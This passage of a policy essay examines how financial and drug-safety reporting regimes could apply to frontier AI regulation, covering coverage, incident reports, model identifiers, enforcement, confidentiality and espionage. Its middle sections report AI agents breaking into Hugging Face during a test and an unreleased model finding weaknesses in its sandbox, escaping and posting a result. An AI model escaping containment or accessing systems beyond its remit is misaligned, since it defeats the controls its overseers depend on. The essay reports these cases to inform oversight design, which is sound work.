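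Its main remedy is less convincing. One private body would test for hacking risks under the federal cybersecurity agency, another for biological risks under the health department, and so on. Regulators had similarly split responsibilities for LTCM in 1998 and British pension funds in 2022, and none of them saw the whole danger. The institute proposes that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation keep the agencies informed. The stability council has a similar job in finance, and Thomas describes such committees as "cumbersome".

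Thomas would reduce industry's influence by giving independent members a majority on the board, as FINRA does with 12 public governors and 10 from industry. He would fund the regulator through a charge on computing providers, which he considers steadier than yearly votes in Congress. Such a charge would not rule out staff cuts, since the Treasury decided to cut the Office of Financial Research's staff by more than half even though fees on banks fund the office. A private self-regulator would be harder to shrink, although its federal supervisor would approve the budget under Thomas's plan.

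Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, accepts that self-regulators could play a part in AI but rejects the idea that they could replace public oversight. The Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, whom Kahn quotes, understands the practical case for starting with a voluntary system but wants a clear plan for making it compulsory.

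### The six conditions applied to AI

Coverage is the easiest condition for AI to meet. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American companies at the frontier, while 3,999 advisers file Form PF. Officials already know which companies these are, and a company that split itself up to stay below a spending threshold would probably be easy to catch.

This will get harder if dangerous abilities become cheap to develop. A small developer could then be dangerous, as the unregistered Reedley laboratory might have been. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this. Foreign models that anyone can download are another gap. Thomas would make the American companies that offer these models to customers responsible for testing them. That would put the duty on businesses that regulators can reach, as happens when banks report their clients' swaps.

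The second condition, content, is much harder to meet. A fund's leverage shows how small a fall in prices would wipe it out. No figure about an AI model gives a comparable margin of safety. Suppose a developer reports that its model passed 60 percent of its hacking tests in March and 90 percent in June. The model may have become more dangerous, or the developer may have given it more time to think. If next year's model passes 99 percent, the tests can hardly distinguish it from a far more capable one. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) says that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment" and that developers' test results often don't state how uncertain they are.

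Finance's measures are also weaker than they look. Archegos's leverage fell in the months before it collapsed, and estimates of the basis trade differ widely. Officials can also count some events without agreeing on a unit of risk, as the select-agent programme does with laboratories' releases. Incident reports are therefore easier to copy from the older regimes than periodic reports of how much risk a company holds.

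Keeping information current is also harder for AI, because a developer can change a model's abilities in a day by connecting it to new tools or giving it more computing time. The tests that Hassabis proposes would need updating perhaps every quarter. Nguyen and colleagues would rather certify a company's process for monitoring its models than one version of a model at one moment.

Hassabis's 30-day review has an advantage over Form PF because it takes place before customers can use the model. But companies use and test models internally well before that. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and Kahn describes another case involving an unreleased OpenAI model. The model had conflicting instructions, including one to post a result on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, but it was running in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to cut it off from most of the internet. It spent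 an hour finding weaknesses in the sandbox, got out and posted the result. A review that begins a month before release could easily start too late to catch this. Thomas would require tests for models that a company uses only internally.

It is easy to link data about developers, which are few and well known, and much harder to link data about the businesses that depend on their models. Those businesses could use codes like the LEI. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes that running copies of an AI system carry identifiers, so that an investigator could find out whom to contact after an accident. GLEIF also offers a digitally signed form of the LEI that lets a person prove they act for a company, and an AI agent could carry one for the same purpose.

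A legal entity identifier (LEI) would show which company is responsible for an agent, but not which model the agent runs on. Derivatives reports needed a product code as well, because an LEI identifies a party to a trade but not what was traded. If records of agents included both an LEI and a model code, an official could find every hospital and airline whose agents run on a faulty model, instead of just listing the companies that use AI.

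The fifth condition, analysis, depends partly on historical data. In 1999 the CDC could compare reports about the rotavirus vaccine with older hospital records, but nobody has years of records showing how often AI agents normally try to escape their test environments.

This is a smaller problem for events that should almost never happen. Six very unusual cases were enough to pause the Janssen vaccine. Similarly, one case of a model breaking out of a sandbox justifies an investigation. An assistant that gave slightly worse medical advice to millions of people would be more like Vioxx, and reports would probably miss the harm.

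Analysts also need developers to know what their own systems can do. A hedge fund knows its own positions, even if it hides them. An AI developer has to test its systems to find out what they can do, and it can be wrong, as Dugway was when it shipped live anthrax it believed was dead. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that relying on developers' knowledge may be "disturbing", but expect it to be necessary for the foreseeable future, even with strong regulation and many more outside auditors.

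A badly designed rule could leave developers knowing less about the dangers of their models. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if finding a dangerous ability brings a company under regulation, companies have a reason not to look. Kolt and colleagues worry that a duty to disclose test results may discourage rigorous tests. They suggest protecting companies from legal liability that arises from reporting. That would reduce companies' fear of lawsuits, but not of bad publicity or a blocked release. Drug regulation handles this problem better, because a company can't sell a new drug without running trials first.

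Analysts would also be expensive. Thomas says a good AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year and argues that Congress would never let civil servants earn that much. At that price, the Office of Financial Research's whole planned budget for pay and benefits in 2027 would pay for about 24 people.

The last condition is that officials can act on what they learn. The EU has given its officials strong powers over models, California's emergency office has almost none, and US federal officials have had to improvise. Thomas recounts that when Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department imposed export controls and forced the company to disable it. The White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Both restrictions ended after informal negotiations.

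The government can use export controls to act quickly without a new regulator. But these controls exist to keep technology from foreigners, and a company can't predict when officials will use them for something else. They are also useless once a developer has published a model's weights, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied the way the FDA can have a bad drug taken off the shelves.

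### False assurance

Some critics fear that reports will make AI companies look supervised when they aren't. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, argued that transparency will "continue to fall short" without binding federal standards, and that independent audits must be mandatory. Nguyen and colleagues add that if AI companies pay their own evaluators, the arrangement will resemble bond issuers' payments to the agencies that rated their bonds, which damaged public trust in 2008.

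The older regimes give some support to the worry that collecting data can falsely reassure officials. The Bank of England's 2018 exercise on pension schemes' margin calls was reassuring, and officials might have been more nervous in 2022 without it.

One reply is that officials can be honest about how little a test shows. Nguyen and colleagues want any new body to state that its early evaluations are provisional. The Bank's exercise would have been less reassuring if everyone had remembered how much it left out. Another reply is that binding standards can create false comfort too, since banks can break them, as SVB apparently did for months.

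The objection that companies can treat a regulator's silence as approval applies better to reports that nobody has to answer. The FDA publishes quarterly lists of potential safety signals, which let outsiders follow what became of each one. A company can hardly claim that the FDA's silence means approval when the agency has publicly listed its drug as under review.

### Secret reports

Most AI reports will be confidential, so outsiders can't check whether companies file them honestly or whether officials read them. Form PF's 72-hour reports already have this problem.

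Kolt and colleagues propose giving independent experts much of the safety information that other developers receive, with companies' names removed from some of it. Removing names works badly in an industry with so few developers, although the small number makes coverage easy. The SEC can publish totals for thousands of advisers without exposing any of them, but if California announces that it received one critical incident report last year, journalists will need to call only a handful of companies to find out which one filed it. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that readers may be able to guess a company from the tests it describes.

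Nguyen and colleagues propose three levels of disclosure: public ratings, confidential findings for the company, and classified details of dangerous abilities. They want the levels fixed before the first classified finding, because national-security secrecy tends to spread when nobody has defined its limits. A tiered system seems better than publishing everything. The FDA's experience with raw vaccine reports suggests that outsiders will often misread unchecked data, and a public description of how a model escaped its sandbox could help somebody repeat the escape.

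Another option is to publish confidential records after a delay. The Federal Reserve published Silicon Valley Bank's supervisory records within weeks of the bank's failure. A law could require regulators to do the same after any serious AI incident, and to publish a sample of files from cases that ended well.

### Spies

Collecting secret information creates a target for theft. Nguyen and colleagues point out that no FINRA examination has ever produced information that was itself a national security asset, but an AI evaluator would soon do so. A body with early access to every leading company's unreleased models would become one of the most valuable espionage targets in the world. A thief could also use a report on a model's hacking capabilities to decide which model to steal.

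Older regimes have handled sensitive data, but their records were less attractive targets for theft than records on AI would be. The Office of Financial Research's loan records, for example, would interest a rival trader more than a foreign military.

The risk depends heavily on what the government keeps. A date, a description of an incident and the number of agents involved are far less useful to a spy than a copy of the model. Kolt and colleagues propose sending the most dangerous details only to the agencies that need them. Officials could also examine models on the company's premises and keep only their conclusions. Or an AI regulator could copy the FDA's Sentinel system and ask every developer to run the same search on its own agents' activity logs and report only the number of matches.

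That would protect the logs, but the regulator would have to know what to search for and trust each developer to run the search properly. The drawback of spreading the files among agencies is that no single analyst would see them all. A spy who broke into any one of the agencies with information about LTCM would have learned very little, but the officials who worked there also learned very little.
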